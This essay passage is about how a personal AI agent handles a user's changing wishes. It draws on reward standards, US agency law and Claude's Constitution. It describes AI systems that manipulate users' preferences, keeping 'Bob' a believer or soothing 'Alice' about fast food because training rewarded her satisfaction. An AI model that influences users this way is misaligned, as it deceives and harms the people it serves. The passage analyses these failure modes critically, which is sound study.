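Initial reward can give an AI a reason to influence a user's later wishes, even though the standard ignores those wishes. If Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one and draw him back if he loses interest. The standard can also push people away from their original wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves the original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him unhappy.

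Final reward has the same flaw that Schelling found in Ahab's gratitude. Alice's approval at the end doesn't show that the assistant treated her well, because the assistant helped produce that approval.

The eighth standard prevents such harm by giving every possible Alice a veto. But if one possible Alice would resent being kept on a diet and another would resent being helped off it, the assistant can do neither.

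These examples are simple and deliberately constructed, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without solving the problem. Their model doesn't let people say directly how they feel about being influenced, but a personal agent could ask. Alice, for example, might welcome healthy recipes but not want an assistant to reassure her about fast food.

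If an agent may have caused a user's preference to change, it should treat the new wish as weaker evidence of what the user wants. An agent that logs its own suggestions to guard against feedback loops could tell Alice, "You asked me in March to refuse fast food, and I've suggested it nine times since." It could then stop suggesting fast food for a few weeks before treating the new wish as a standing preference.

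### What the law expects of a human agent

People have long hired others to act for them, and the law has had to deal with clients who change their minds. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains an influential summary of the US rules. The person giving the instructions is the *principal*. Four sections bear most directly on conflicting wishes:

- **Section 2.01.** An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act.
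- **Section 3.09.** Authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree.
- **Section 3.10.** The principal can revoke authority at any time, whatever the two have agreed, and revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it.
- **Section 8.09.** The agent must stay within its authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions.

The timing in section 2.01 matters most for an agent with a long memory. Suppose the traveller has a standing order for a flight to Denver every Monday, and then an email shows that the Denver project has ended. Even if the traveller hasn't cancelled the order, a human assistant would probably no longer have the authority to keep buying tickets.

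These rules also favour the user's present wishes in the takeaway case. A human assistant told "no takeaway" on Sunday and "order the noodles" on Tuesday would have a duty to follow the lawful Tuesday instruction. Schelling describes the same principle elsewhere in the law. A weight-loss camp can't hold a guest who asks to leave, even if the guest begged the staff beforehand not to let them go.

The law recognises some powers that the principal can't freely withdraw. Under section 3.12, these include powers given as security, which protect someone else's legal interest. Section 3.08 also lets people grant written authority that continues after they lose the capacity to make decisions. An everyday preference, such as wanting noodles on a Tuesday, doesn't fall under either exception.

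The precedent is stronger for stopping an agent than for making it act. An agent that keeps buying tickets after the traveller has told it to stop commits them to costs they don't want, while one that waits half an hour before ordering dinner makes no commitment on the user's behalf. A short delay that the user requested therefore fits the purpose of the rules better than a refusal does.

Zhao and colleagues support their look-or-ask standard for ambiguous instructions with the older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958). Under section 44, comment c, an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act. "Get me noodles" could mean that the user has dropped the rule, has forgotten it or wants an exception. A sensible human assistant would mention the rule and ask which the user means.

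The law also takes account of how an agent obtained the principal's agreement. Under Section 8.06, the principal's consent excuses otherwise disloyal conduct, such as taking a commission from a restaurant, only if the agent acted in good faith, disclosed the important facts and dealt fairly. If Alice's assistant earned money from her fast-food orders, her new enthusiasm wouldn't be enough to excuse it. This rule adds to the eight standards, which differ mainly over which of Alice's wishes should count. But it wouldn't cover an assistant that had no conflict of interest and soothed her only because its training had rewarded it for satisfying her.

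### What Anthropic wants from Claude

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training its Claude models. The document calls for Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can raise its concerns but should still respect the user's wishes. It should also ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

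Claude should also consider users' long-term wellbeing, not only what they want right now, without being paternalistic. Askell and colleagues describe manipulation, flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. By these standards, an assistant should neither soothe Alice's worries to keep her satisfied nor lecture her about noodles.

The constitution doesn't say what an agent should do when a user who made a rule against takeaway asks it to order noodles. The user's autonomy supports ordering them, and their wellbeing may support waiting. Since the user also made the rule, respecting their autonomy could mean taking both instructions seriously. The closest guidance is to mention the concern and then do as the user wishes, which here would mean reminding them of the rule before ordering. A delay would also fit if the user had asked for one in advance.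 Askell and colleagues admit that it is difficult to decide how much latitude to give users, and the document describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, not how it always does.

Reliance on Claude is acceptable when the person "would endorse on reflection" that reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. Similarly, a traveller who lets an agent choose their seats for years would probably be happy with that on reflection, but a user who has said they want to learn to cook might not be happy with an agent that orders dinner every night.

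An agent has to guess what a user would endorse on reflection, and it may have influenced what the user would endorse. A rule the user made when calm and unhurried is better evidence than the agent's guess, if the user made it freely and hasn't since reconsidered it.
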